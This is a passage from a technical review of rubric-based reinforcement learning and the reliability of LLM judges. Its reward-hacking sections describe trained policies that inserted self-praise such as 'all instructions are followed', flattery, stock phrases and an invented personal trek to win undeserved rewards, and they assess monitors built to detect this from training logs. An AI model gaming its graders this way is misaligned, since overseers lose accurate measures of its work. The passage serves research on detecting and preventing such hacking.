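In the control, where the edit left the required content in place, 6.9 percent of awards disappeared with GPT-4o-mini and 5.0 percent with GPT-5.4-mini, either because the judge was inconsistent or because the edit damaged the answer. When the edit deleted the required content, 18.0 and 30.2 percent disappeared, so both judges still gave most of the awards without it. After subtracting the control losses, the missing content accounts for roughly 11 points with GPT-4o-mini and 25 with GPT-5.4-mini.

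The control cannot show whether GPT-5.5 deleted all of the required content, and the paper reports no check of this. If some of it remained, credit given after the deletion might have been deserved. Complete deletion is difficult. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a model tried to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes. A panel of models rejected 55 of 126 attempts, and in 29 of those the fact was still at least partly present.

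Those 29 cases are 23 percent of the attempts. If the same share of GPT-5.5's deletions was incomplete, and the judges kept those awards at the control's rate, the survival rates for complete deletions would be about 79 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 62 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-4o-mini's rate would fall to one half only if 74 percent of the deletions were incomplete, and GPT-5.4-mini's only if 44 percent were. Incomplete deletions therefore make the exact rates uncertain, but they probably don't change the finding that most awards survived.

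Some of the original awards may also have been for content that the answer never contained. In those cases GPT-5.5 had nothing to delete, and the award was wrong both before and after the edit.

### Why judges miss an omission

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) avoided the problem of incomplete edits by assembling short science answers from prepared sentences, so that the content of each answer was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers against lists of ten claims. It accepted 10.4 percent of the absent claims and rejected only 0.1 percent of the present ones. One answer about refrigerators says that expansion cools the refrigerant but never mentions a valve, yet the judge credited it with the claim that the refrigerant passes through an expansion valve. As with the patient's location, the judge accepted a related statement in place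 of the required one.

Zhu's rate of 10 percent is far below the 70 to 82 percent in the deletion test, and the difference between the judges is only one possible reason. Each of Zhu's claims states a single fact, and the answers repeat those claims word for word, so Zhu expects more errors with realistic rubrics. Zhu's rate also covers all absent claims, while the deletion test includes only criteria that the judge had already passed, so it overrepresents those that the judge passes easily. In Zhu's data, 5 of the 130 claims account for 25 of the 85 errors, so a judge with a low average error rate can still be unreliable on particular criteria.

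Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on HealthBench's criteria. They had a small model write two answers, one that met a criterion and one that violated it. The judge correctly changed its verdict in only 37.7 percent of 493 pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the criterion's meaning, the verdict changed in 16.8 percent of cases for one model's answers and 32.2 percent for another's. Some of the pairs may not have differed as intended, so these results are weaker evidence than Zhu's.

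According to Fox and colleagues, omissions are hard to detect because they leave the judge with no text to identify as wrong. They compared clinical notes with flawed versions of the same notes and measured how often a judge scored the flawed version lower, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models detect omitted text poorly but do substantially better when placeholders mark the gaps, which supports Fox and colleagues' explanation.

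Fox and colleagues detected omissions better when they listed the facts established in the consultation and checked the note for each one. This method flagged 24.6 percent of the notes with an omission and 2.7 percent of the complete ones. The best of the eight ordinary designs that gave scores flagged 8.3 and 6.5 percent, respectively. Splitting the judgment into several abstract qualities did not help, with a result of 0.57 on omissions.

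A rubric should have an advantage here because it tells the judge what to look for, but only if the criterion names something specific. "Asks where the patient lives" is like an item on a list of facts. "Considers the patient's location" is more like an abstract quality, and a judge can find support for it in almost any sentence about regions.

### Three scores instead of one

The repair in *MetaRubric* changes both the judging and the rubric. For each criterion, the judge now gives three scores between 0 and 1:

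- **Satisfaction:** whether the answer correctly fulfills the requirement
- **Coverage:** whether the required information or action is present
- **Support:** whether the answer and the permitted evidence back this up

The criterion's final score is the lowest of the three. If the judge gives the remark about regional guidelines 0.9 for satisfaction but 0 for coverage, the final score is 0. Coverage alone is not enough either, since an answer that reports the wrong sample size contains a sample size but fails on satisfaction.

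The judge returns all three scores in one reply, so its mistakes are likely to be related. Suppose it wrongly passes an empty answer on each score 70 percent of the time. The answer would then pass all three scores 34 percent of the time if the mistakes were independent, but 70 percent of the time if the judge always made the same mistake on all three. The paper does not repeat the deletion test with the new scoring, so it is unknown how many false awards the three scores prevent.

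Two further terms apply to the whole answer. The first caps the rubric reward at a score for how well the evidence supports the answer's claims overall. The second multiplies the result by a factor between 0.5 and 1, which falls if the answer is off topic, incoherent or padded. Padding was a large part of the problem with the medical answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, so this factor could help even where no award is vacuous.

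### Paired prompts and a separate reader

The researchers also pair each training prompt with a copy in which one relevant fact is different, such as a patient's age being 60 instead of 40. Each version has its own rubric. A generic answer that ignores age might fit both prompts, but it will miss the age-dependent criteria in at least one of the rubrics.

GRPO compares eight answers to the original prompt and eight to the changed one in a single group of 16. If all eight original answers scored 0.8 and all eight others scored 0.4, GRPO would reinforce the first eight and discourage the rest, even though no answer scored higher than another to the same prompt. If each prompt had its own group, these answers would give no training signal.

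Another part of the reward depends less on the judge. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reads the policy's answer and uses it to answer multiple-choice questions about the case. Its share of correct choices, weighted by importance, counts for 0.3 in the total reward, compared with 1 for the rubric. In one example, the user wants a message to a patient rewritten, and the question is how long the patient should wait for an improvement before coming back. The correct option is another two to three days. If the rewritten message says only to return if things do not improve, the small model has no basis for choosing. The researchers kept only training questions that the small model got wrong without seeing an answer.

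These questions test stated facts, so they are less suited to checking acts such as asking for the patient's location. The answers to HealthBench-Hard, the benchmark's most difficult subset, also gave the reader little useful information. Guessing among four options would be correct 25 percent of the time. With Qwen3-4B as the policy, the reader chose correctly 29.5 percent of the time before training, 31.1 percent after ordinary GRPO and 34.9 percent after the full method.

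### Rewording without changing the meaning

The rubric changes between stages of training. A language model reads the policy's answers and proposes a clearer description of an ambiguous criterion. The new wording must improve agreement with reference judgments on 20 held-out cases by more than 0.02, and a separate review must confirm that it preserves the original requirement. This review prevents the rubric from drifting toward whatever the policy already does. It also allows "considers" to become "asks for" only if the reviewer agrees that the criterion originally meant asking.

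GPT-5.4-mini is both the training judge and the reviewer, and it also writes the revisions and the reference judgments. In the deletion test, it kept 69.8 percent of its awards after the required content was removed. The prompt for the reference judgments tells the model to cite specific evidence from the answer, which may make it more careful, but a revision could still pass because both sets of verdicts contain the same mistake.

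By the end of training on HealthBench, the method had revised 45.2 percent of the criteria, 4,727 in all, and the average description had grown from 40.8 to 46.3 words. The paper's settings allow at most one proposed revision between stages, which is hard to reconcile with so many revised criteria.

Between stages, the method also raises the weights for kinds of criteria that the policy often misses. No weight can rise by more than a fifth, and a less important class of criterion can't receive a higher weight than a more important one.

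### Results on medical questions

The researchers tested three small models on PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical abstracts, and on HealthBench-Hard, where they report the score for accuracy. They compared their method with ordinary GRPO and three related training algorithms. The table gives the best of those three in each row.

| Policy | Test | Untrained | GRPO | Best other algorithm | *MetaRubric* |
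|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | PubMedQA | 52.6 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | PubMedQA | 44.2 | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b | PubMedQA | 48.0 | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench-Hard | 8.83 | 10.56 | 13.28 | 13.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | HealthBench-Hard | 4.24 | 7.15 | 9.72 | 10.34 |
| Gemma-e2b | HealthBench-Hard | 11.23 | 13.07 | 14.94 | 15.68 |

The paper emphasizes gains over GRPO of 6.0 to 20.4 points on PubMedQA and 2.5 to 3.2 on HealthBench-Hard. But another training algorithm achieved most of these gains and beat the full method in one of the six comparisons. On PubMedQA, the full method leads the best alternative by 0.2 to 1.8 points, or one to nine of the 500 questions. Each configuration ran only once, so leads this small could be due to chance.

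Like GPQA-Diamond, PubMedQA has fixed answers, so its scores do not depend on a judge. But its training rubrics include the correct answer as a criterion, so part of the training reward resembles a right-or-wrong check.

The paper doesn't report how much computation the judging adds. The judge gives all three scores in a single reply, so they don't triple the number of calls to it, but the reader has to answer several questions about each answer, and the revisions need more calls between stages.

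### Which part carries the gain

The researchers trained the 4B models without parts of the method and tested them on HealthBench-Hard and on MMOral-OPG, a set of questions about dental X-rays. In the table, the evidence checks are the coverage and support scores and the limit based on overall support. The scores for the two reduced versions are calculated from the drops the paper reports.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard | MMOral-OPG |
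|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| GRPO | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| Full method | 13.02 | 26.35 |
| Without the evidence checks | 11.80 | 23.76 |
| With wording and weights frozen | 9.85 | 21.95 |
| Retrained on the final rubric, no further changes | 9.04 | 21.78 |

Changing the rubric during training contributes the most. Freezing its wording and weights lowered scores by 3.17 points on HealthBench-Hard and 4.40 on MMOral-OPG, while removing the evidence checks lowered them by 1.22 and 2.59. Revised wording mattered more on HealthBench-Hard, and adjusted weights mattered more on MMOral-OPG.

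With the rubric frozen, the method scored below ordinary GRPO on both tests, even though it still had the evidence checks, the paired prompts and the reader's questions. There is therefore no evidence here that the direct defenses against vacuous credit improve a policy by themselves, although they appear to help when the rubric also changes.

A new policy trained on the final rubric gained only 0.21 and 1.19 points over the untrained model, less than ordinary GRPO gained with the original rubric. This suggests that the revisions did not work mainly by making criteria clearer, since clearer criteria should have helped the new policy too. The paper suggests that the order of the changes matters because each revision responds to what the policy is getting wrong at that stage. That is plausible, but each configuration was run only once, so the gap may partly reflect chance.

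## Judges given a known preference for certain phrases

A policy can also earn undeserved credit by praising its own answer. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, with another copy of the model as the judge. Early in their experiments, the policy began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed", and the judge gave high rewards to answers that did not deserve them.

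In one example, a teacher asked for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. After most of the jokes, the policy added a note on which instructions the joke met, such as mentioning the number 3 and including a fruit. It then claimed that the whole set met the requirements, revised one joke and printed the full set twice more. The criteria in these rubrics restate the user's instructions, so the notes give the judge verdicts it can copy.

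The first remedy He and colleagues used was to train a better judge. They trained it to imitate human verdicts on about 5,000 prompts, then rewarded it for agreeing with human experts on about 14,000 more. Its agreement with people, measured as an F1 score, rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 0.723.

The second remedy was to add two criteria to every rubric. One requires the answer to be free of oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires its last sentence to be complete. The reward in this system is 1 if the answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, so an answer that fails either new criterion gets 0.

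According to the paper, the two criteria solved the problem completely. Its evidence is one pair of example answers for each remedy, and it doesn't report how often the self-praise occurred before or after. Removing the self-praise also doesn't make an answer correct. In the pair for the improved judge, the user asks for an invitation to a dragon-themed party with only five exclamation points. The policy trained with the original judge kept counting its exclamation points and rewriting the invitation. The policy trained with the improved judge wrote just the invitation, but used ten exclamation points.

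The same experiments compared the all-or-nothing reward with an additive one. The untrained model met every criterion in 51.4 percent of the test conversations, compared with 58.1 percent after all-or-nothing training and 53.6 percent after additive training. This test favors the all-or-nothing reward because both require answers to meet every criterion, but the additive reward still did better on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, at 64.4 percent against 56.4. The paper reports 55.7 percent for an equal mixture of the two rewards, but the three category scores it prints average 52.8.

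### Flattery and a filter against it

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, found similar habits in a policy they were training for creative writing, empathy and instruction following. The habits appeared mainly in the first stages of training, which covered only a few skills. To find the causes, they sorted the answers with unusually high rewards by recurring pattern, then wrote a filter for the later stages.

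The filter sets the reward to zero if an answer opens with a sentence praising the user's question or contains statements praising the answer itself, however good the answer is otherwise. "This is a great question" counts as flattery, but calling artificial intelligence an interesting field does not, because it praises the subject. The rules check only the first sentence for flattery, so a policy could avoid the penalty by moving the compliment to the second.

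The filter also catches notes that call the answer accurate and well organized, but not notes about the answer's limits. The rules against hedging in *Kimi K2* also discourage warranted warnings, a problem this filter avoids.

Huang and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the filter stopped the sudden jumps in reward that had spoiled earlier runs and let them train for longer. In both systems, many things besides the policy's flattery or self-praise might have affected the judge's scores, so it is hard to know how much each phrase raised them.

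### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, approach this problem by giving the judge a preference of known size. They start by dividing a judge's score into three parts:

score = quality + bias + noise

Quality is the score the answer deserves, bias is what the judge adds for features it happens to favor, and noise is random error. Reward hacking means that average bias rises during training while average quality stays level or falls. In an ordinary training run, only the sum of the three, the judge's score, is visible.

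Their test system, CHERRL, makes one bias visible by adding it deliberately. One judge scores the answer against the rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge, which uses the same language model, checks only whether the answer contains one particular feature. The training reward is

rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

where the bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. A mediocre answer with a rubric score of 0.6 and the feature thus earns 1.1, more than a perfect answer without it.

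The experiments used four features:

- **Word preference:** certain words or stock phrases, such as "empower" or a closing that begins "feel free"
- **Tone:** blessings and reassuring closings
- **Self-praise:** statements that the answer is good or meets the requirements
- **Format:** a fixed structure, such as exactly three sections

Wang and colleagues treat the rubric score as an unbiased measure of quality, although the language model that assigns it may have preferences of its own. Two of them checked the score by grading a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. That is small next to a bonus of 0.5, but an average difference does not show whether the judge's errors favor particular features.

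### When hacking starts

The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a collection of prompts with explicit constraints. Four features and two collections gave eight settings, and hacking developed in six. The exceptions were the reassuring tone on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench, where the training reward and the rubric score stayed close together.

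According to the paper, this is probably because these features are rare in answers to such prompts. If one answer in a thousand contained a blessing, fewer than 1 percent of groups of eight would include one, and the bonus would have no effect in the other groups.

The experimenters tracked two quantities to date the onset of hacking. The first is the average gap between the training reward and the rubric score, which equals half the share of answers that earn the bonus. The second is the share of high-scoring answers that contain the feature. The onset is the first step at which both quantities, averaged over five neighboring checkpoints, exceed a threshold.

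Any choice of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, so they tried twelve combinations. The gap had to reach 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12, meaning 16, 20 or 24 percent of answers earned the bonus. The share among high-scoring answers had to reach 15, 20, 25 or 30 percent. They used the most common of the twelve dates as the official onset, and the earliest and latest as its range.

The second quantity overstates how common the feature is. An answer counts as high-scoring if its training reward is at least 0.99, which requires a rubric score of only 0.49 with the feature but 0.99 without it. The condition on the gap partly corrects for this because it covers all answers. Neither condition measures quality, so the onset marks when the feature spreads, and the answers may start to get worse earlier or later.

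Five of the researchers also labeled 120 answers from four runs without knowing which training step each answer came from. The labels were no sign, a weak sign or a dominant sign of the feature. All five agreed on 71 percent of the answers, and nearly all disagreements were between neighboring labels. People can therefore recognize these features reliably, but the reported figures do not test whether the features became visible at the calculated onset.

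### How much quality the bonus cost

Models trained on HealthBench were evaluated with the HealthBench test, and models trained on VerInstruct with IFBench, which uses programs to check whether answers follow instructions.

| Reward in training | HealthBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Rubric score only | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| With bonus for certain words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
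| With bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |
| With bonus for tone | 43.2 | no hacking |
| With bonus for format | no hacking | 27.3 |

Compared with training on the rubric score alone, the bonus for self-praise lowered scores the most, by 11.3 points on HealthBench and 9.6 on IFBench. The IFBench result is more convincing because a program scores that test, and self-praise cannot affect how it scores. All three bonuses left the model worse at following instructions than it was before this training. On HealthBench, only the self-praise bonus left the model with a lower score than before, while the other two removed most of the gain from training.

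General tests only partly showed the damage. On Arena-Hard, a test of general conversation, the model trained on VerInstruct with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the self-praise also biased the model that scores Arena-Hard. If so, self-praise can raise scores even when nobody has added a bonus for it.

A bonus for a friendly closing can make the rest of an answer worse, even though a policy could add the phrase to its best answer. While only some answers contain the phrase, one that has it can get a higher reward than one that doesn't, even if its rubric score is 0.4 lower. GRPO then reinforces everything else in the worse answer too. Once every answer contains the phrase, the bonus no longer affects the advantages.

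In the run that rewarded "empower", the policy also repeated the word within answers. Language models that read the training logs described the late answers as stuffed with it. Repetition does not increase a yes-or-no bonus, but the second judge may sometimes miss a single mention, and repeating the word would make the bonus more certain. The paper does not test this explanation.

### Features that already go with good answers

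The onset varied from step 68 to step 478. To explain the differences, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each feature went with good answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. They counted an answer as good if its rubric score was above 0.5, and calculated

odds ratio = (odds of the feature in good answers) / (odds of the feature in other answers)

For example, if 8 percent of good answers and 14 percent of the others contained self-praise, the odds would be 0.08/0.92 and 0.14/0.86, and the odds ratio would be about 0.53. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers.

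| Training prompts | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |

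Within each collection, features with higher odds ratios have earlier onsets. This makes sense because the average benefit of including a feature is the bonus plus the difference in rubric score between answers with and without it. With a bonus of 0.5, if self-praising answers score 0.3 lower on the rubric, the average benefit of self-praise is only 0.2, and GRPO reinforces it weakly. A feature that is equally common in good and bad answers has an average benefit of the full 0.5.

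However, each collection has only three features, and the pattern is less consistent between collections. The format on VerInstruct and the words on HealthBench have similar odds ratios, 0.86 and 0.91, but their onsets are 210 steps apart. The odds ratio also doesn't account for how common a feature is at the start. The paper attributes the lack of hacking in two settings to the rarity of the feature, and rarity could also have delayed the onset in some of the other six.

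A further experiment repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Larger bonuses brought the onset forward, from step 133 to step 70 for the words on HealthBench and from step 316 to step 262 for the format on VerInstruct. The paper says that features with lower odds ratios took longer to find at every bonus size, but its own figures contradict this:

| Bonus | Format on VerInstruct: odds ratio | Onset | Words on HealthBench: odds ratio | Onset |
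|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 316 | 0.79 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 301 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 262 | 0.87 | 70 |

At bonus sizes of 0.3 and 1.0, the format has the higher odds ratio but the later onset. When the odds ratios are calculated from only the first 30 steps, this is true at all three bonus sizes. The claim that features found in good answers are discovered sooner is therefore supported only by the order within each collection, at a single bonus size.

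### Features that are hard to write

In five of the six runs, the features' frequency rose by at least 40 percent in the 100 steps after the onset. The exception was the format on VerInstruct. With a bonus of 0.5, its share took 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent, while the favored phrases on HealthBench went from 20 to 60 percent in 18 steps.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the format spread slowly because a small model has trouble producing it. They directly asked the untrained Qwen3-4B for each feature 300 times. It produced the requested words every time, the tone 98.7 percent of the time and self-praise 95 percent, but the format only 66 percent.

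The experiments with other bonus sizes fit this explanation. A larger bonus did not make the format spread faster. The rise from 20 to 30 percent took 140 steps with a bonus of 0.3 and 143 with a bonus of 1.0. If the policy had merely lacked an incentive, more than tripling the bonus should have sped up the rise.

Only one run was slow, and its slowness has at least two possible causes. The model may have found the format hard to write, or the format's fixed structure may often conflict with the constraints in VerInstruct prompts and lower the rubric score. Training a larger model that can easily write the format would help separate these explanations.

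### Dating the onset from training logs

Developers of ordinary systems do not have separate scores for quality and bias. Wang and colleagues therefore built an agent that looks for hacking in the training logs, which contain the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the policy is exploiting, counts how often the suspected feature appears, and narrows down the step where it began to spread.

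The better version of the agent missed the official onset by an average of 20 steps on the six runs with hacking. Most of this error came from the slow format run, where its date was 82 steps late but still within the range. In the other five runs, it was off by 4 to 16 steps. Four of its six dates fell within the range, and the other two were 5 and 6 steps too early. Each run cost about five cents to analyze.

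A general-purpose coding agent that used the same language model was off by 33 steps on average, mostly because of one error of 104 steps. Two simpler monitors examined three answers at each of 16 training steps without comparing the steps, and both missed the hacking in all three HealthBench runs. A closing such as "feel free to ask" looks suspicious only when it appears in nearly every answer.

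The agent was better at identifying when the hacking occurred than what kind of hacking it was. On the HealthBench run that rewarded "feel free" closings, it noticed the phrase but described the problem as answers getting longer. A developer who acted on that description might shorten the answers and leave the bias toward the phrase in place.

All six test runs contained hacking, so the results can't show how often the agent raises false alarms. The two runs without hacking would have been a natural test of this, though two are too few to establish a rate. The agent also read the logs of completed runs, so it could confirm a suspicion by looking at later steps, which a monitor that has to warn developers during training cannot do.

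### When the criterion itself invites the phrase

CHERRL gives the judge a preference for a phrase that isn't in the rubric. A rubric can also favor certain phrases if it has a phrasing-anchored criterion, which an answer can satisfy by using certain words without the substance the criterion was meant to check. In the RubricHub example about the red foot, an answer earns 6 points for calm reassurance, and a stock sentence telling the patient not to panic might earn them.

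The method could not detect a policy that exploited this criterion. Its supposedly unbiased judge uses the same rubric and would also give the 6 points, so there would be no gap between the training reward and the rubric score, and the gain would count as quality. Isolating the effect of wording would require training on two rubrics that differ only in how they phrase a criterion, then comparing the answers by a separate measure.

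The incentive also differs in size. The smallest bonus tested was 0.3, as much as nine of 30 equally weighted criteria worth about 0.03 each. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, naming one item from the rubric raised the reward by an average of 0.07 on the same scale. The experiments do not show how small a bonus must be before a policy fails to find it. A single phrase can also affect more than one criterion, and under an all-or-nothing reward, a claim that all instructions were followed could decide the whole reward.

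With these reservations, the findings suggest which criteria to worry about. Calm reassurance is easy to write and probably common in good medical answers, so a policy would likely find a stock phrase for it early and adopt it quickly.

A style rubric in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* may be a real case of this problem. It rewards concrete physical details and insights that come from lived experience. Asked when it had felt most alive, the original model replied that it has no personal experiences, while the trained model described the third day of a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. Huang and colleagues present the trained model's answer as an example of a more human style. But a language model has no lived experience, so the surest way to satisfy these criteria is to invent some. The researchers' filter would let the answer through because it contains no praise for the user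 or for the answer itself.

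## Ambiguous criteria and inconsistent verdicts

A criterion that requires calm reassurance without defining it leaves the judge to decide how calm a response must be. The reward becomes noisy if the judge applies a different standard each time. If the judge consistently favors one kind of answer, the policy learns to write that kind of answer.

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways a rubric can fail into eight types. The examples come from the paper's guide for annotators.

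| Failure | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | An evaluative word has no explanation of what would satisfy it | "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Non-atomic | One item contains several requirements, with no rule for partial credit | A single 10-point item asks for a clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging summary |
| Ungrounded | A checkable requirement comes without the facts needed to check it | "Totals are correct", for 30 invoices, with no list of the totals |
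| Misaligned or rigid | The rubric grades the wrong thing or is needlessly strict | A haiku must include five academic citations |
| Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the user asked for | For a 200-word email with a subject line, the rubric grades only tone and grammar |
| Hackable | Quantity alone can earn full marks | A recommendation earns 5 points for ten pros and 5 for ten cons, relevant or not |
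| Low signal | Good and bad answers score about the same | A database query earns points for being helpful and having a suitable tone |
| Redundant | Several criteria pay for the same quality | Separate points for clear writing, clarity of prose and being easy to understand |

The first three problems make verdicts unreliable. The next two make the rubric measure the wrong thing, and the last three make its scores less useful even when each criterion is well defined.

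Qi and colleagues, most of whom work at the data company Snorkel AI, developed the list from 85 rubrics in five collections, two written by people and three by machines. Three experts first wrote free-form criticisms, which GPT-5.2 turned into a draft list. Over four rounds, the experts labeled rubrics separately, noted problems the list did not cover, and revised it together until nobody found anything new. GPT-5.2 was instructed to produce seven to ten types that a person could tell apart in under 30 seconds, so the total of eight is partly a design choice.

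In a final round, pairs of experts agreed on 87 percent of the labels. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The round was probably small. The published agreement figure for every type is 100 percent minus a multiple of 6.7 points, which is how much pairwise agreement falls if three people label ten rubrics and split on one.

### Detecting the flaws automatically

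Reading every rubric by hand is impractical for a collection like RubricHub, so Qi and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 label 50 test rubrics. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of flaws it found with the share of its flags that were correct. If most rubrics have a flaw, a program that flags every rubric will also get a high F1. The last column of the table estimates the F1 of such a program, assuming that the test rubrics had flaws at the rates in the second and third columns. Those rates are consistent with 19 human-written and 30 machine-written rubrics.

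| Failure | Human-written rubrics with it | Machine-written rubrics with it | GPT-5.2's F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 52.6% | 86.7% | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Non-atomic | 26.3% | 60.0% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ungrounded | 42.1% | 46.7% | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Misaligned or rigid | 63.2% | 20.0% | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Missing criteria | 47.4% | 36.7% | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Hackable | 0.0% | 13.3% | 0.00 | 0.15 |
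| Low signal | 21.1% | 40.0% | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Redundant | 26.3% | 23.3% | 0.64 | 0.39 |

The main result, an F1 of 0.86 for subjective criteria, is hardly better than flagging everything. GPT-5.2 was more useful for finding rigid, missing, low-signal and redundant criteria, but it found none of the hackable rubrics.

Three other diagnostics, which used no labels from a model, measured how often different models preferred the same answer under a rubric, how often weaker models agreed with GPT-5.2, and how much scores varied between answers. For subjective criteria, they also scored 0.84 to 0.85. The clearest improvement was for ungrounded criteria, where the diagnostic based on score variation reached 0.72. Qi and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the highest F1 on the test rubrics themselves, so these results are somewhat optimistic.

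*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) applied the taxonomy to HealthBench Professional, which has 1,135 physician-written criteria. Five models disagreed widely about which criteria and rubrics were flawed. The share of criteria they called non-atomic ranged from 11.4 to 29.6 percent, and the share of rubrics they called hackable ranged from 1.6 to 41.9 percent. Kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the type of flaw. The same models agreed much more about whether answers met the criteria, with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88.

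The table also shows a trade-off between vague and rigid criteria. Machine-written rubrics were more often subjective, while human-written ones were about three times as likely to be misaligned or too strict. Replacing a vague word with a precise requirement can make verdicts more consistent even if the requirement measures the wrong thing.

Flawed rubrics led judges only slightly away from human preferences. When the judge disagreed with people about which of two answers was better, the rubric had 3.66 types of flaw on average, compared with 3.15 when they agreed.

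### How far experts agree

A judge's verdicts are usually checked against experts' verdicts, so disagreement among experts limits how well anyone can measure the judge's accuracy. In the HealthBench data, most cases had two physician graders, and physicians split on 22.5 percent of cases. A judge that matched both physicians whenever they agreed would still match only one when they split, so it could agree with a randomly chosen physician at most about 89 percent of the time (77.5 plus half of 22.5).

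Kappa for these physicians is only about 0.36. They marked criteria as met 77 percent of the time, so two physicians giving random verdicts at that rate would agree on 65 percent of cases. The actual physicians agreed on 77.5 percent, about a third of the way from 65 percent to perfect agreement.

Agreement was higher in *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of law and finance questions. *PRBench* required each criterion to cover one thing and to be objective enough for most readers to agree on the verdict. Two experts who graded answers to 101 questions reached a kappa of 0.589, and GPT-4.1's average kappa with the experts was 0.605. *PRBench* also reports 93.9 percent agreement between experts on whether the criteria are valid, which is a separate question from whether an answer meets them.

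GPT-4.1 can therefore stand in for one of these experts about as well as the other expert can. This does not show that it is accurate when the experts disagree, because neither expert's verdict can be assumed correct.

Clearer criteria might not have made the physicians agree much more. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the identity of the physician accounted for 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts and the criterion for 15.8 percent. The other 81.8 percent came from the particular case and unexplained variation. Physicians disagreed more on criteria with more value-laden wording, but wording, word count and answer length together explained only about 1 percent of the disagreement. The data contain only 30 criterion texts, all from the same consensus process, so wording could have a larger effect among more varied criteria.

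Missing context had a clearer effect. When a conversation was ambiguous or lacked information that someone could have supplied, such as the baby's age in the fever question, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as in conversations without uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. So adding facts to the prompt may increase agreement more than rewording the criterion.

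### When the same judge decides again

Judges also give different verdicts when they repeat a judgment, at rates that vary a lot between tests. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) used rubrics to grade software changes and had GPT-5 judge each criterion five times. The verdict changed at least once for 2 of 100 criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9 of 100 written by Qwen3-32B. The paper attributes these low rates to its instruction that criteria be atomic and self-contained, but this comparison doesn't test that explanation because both models got the same instruction.

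Graded scales offer more ways to disagree than yes-or-no questions. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a judge called Luna gave the same verdict again on 86.6 percent of 82 items with graded scales. Judging the whole rubric at once instead of one criterion at a time changed 11.6 to 24.3 percent of verdicts, depending on the judge.

Judges are also less consistent on some questions than on others. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small models repeatedly choose the better of two answers. Both reversed their choice about 14 percent of the time on average. Each judge never reversed its choice on many of the 29 questions, but did so more than 20 percent of the time on eight others. Asking three times and taking the majority would cut a 10 percent error rate to 2.8 percent if the errors were independent, but it doesn't help on a question where the judge is equally likely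 to choose either answer.

The wording of a criterion can cause errors that running the judge again with the same wording would not reveal. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested judges on Korean customer support dialogues, with each rule phrased positively and negatively in both Korean and English. For a rule about a summary at the end of the dialogue, there were 25 combinations of judge and dialogue in which switching between the positive and negative wording changed the verdict in Korean but not in English. In 23 of them, the negative Korean wording produced the opposite verdict to the other three versions. The test used only 12 dialogues per criterion, so it is weak evidence of how common such errors are, but such a one-sided pattern is unlikely to be random error.

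The judge that Bagaria and colleagues tested usually gave the same verdict after they reversed a criterion's meaning. It could still look perfectly consistent in a test that repeats the same question.

### What random errors do to a ranking

Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria, and each verdict has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. One answer truly meets one more criterion than its rival. The chance that the judge ranks them the wrong way round follows in four steps:

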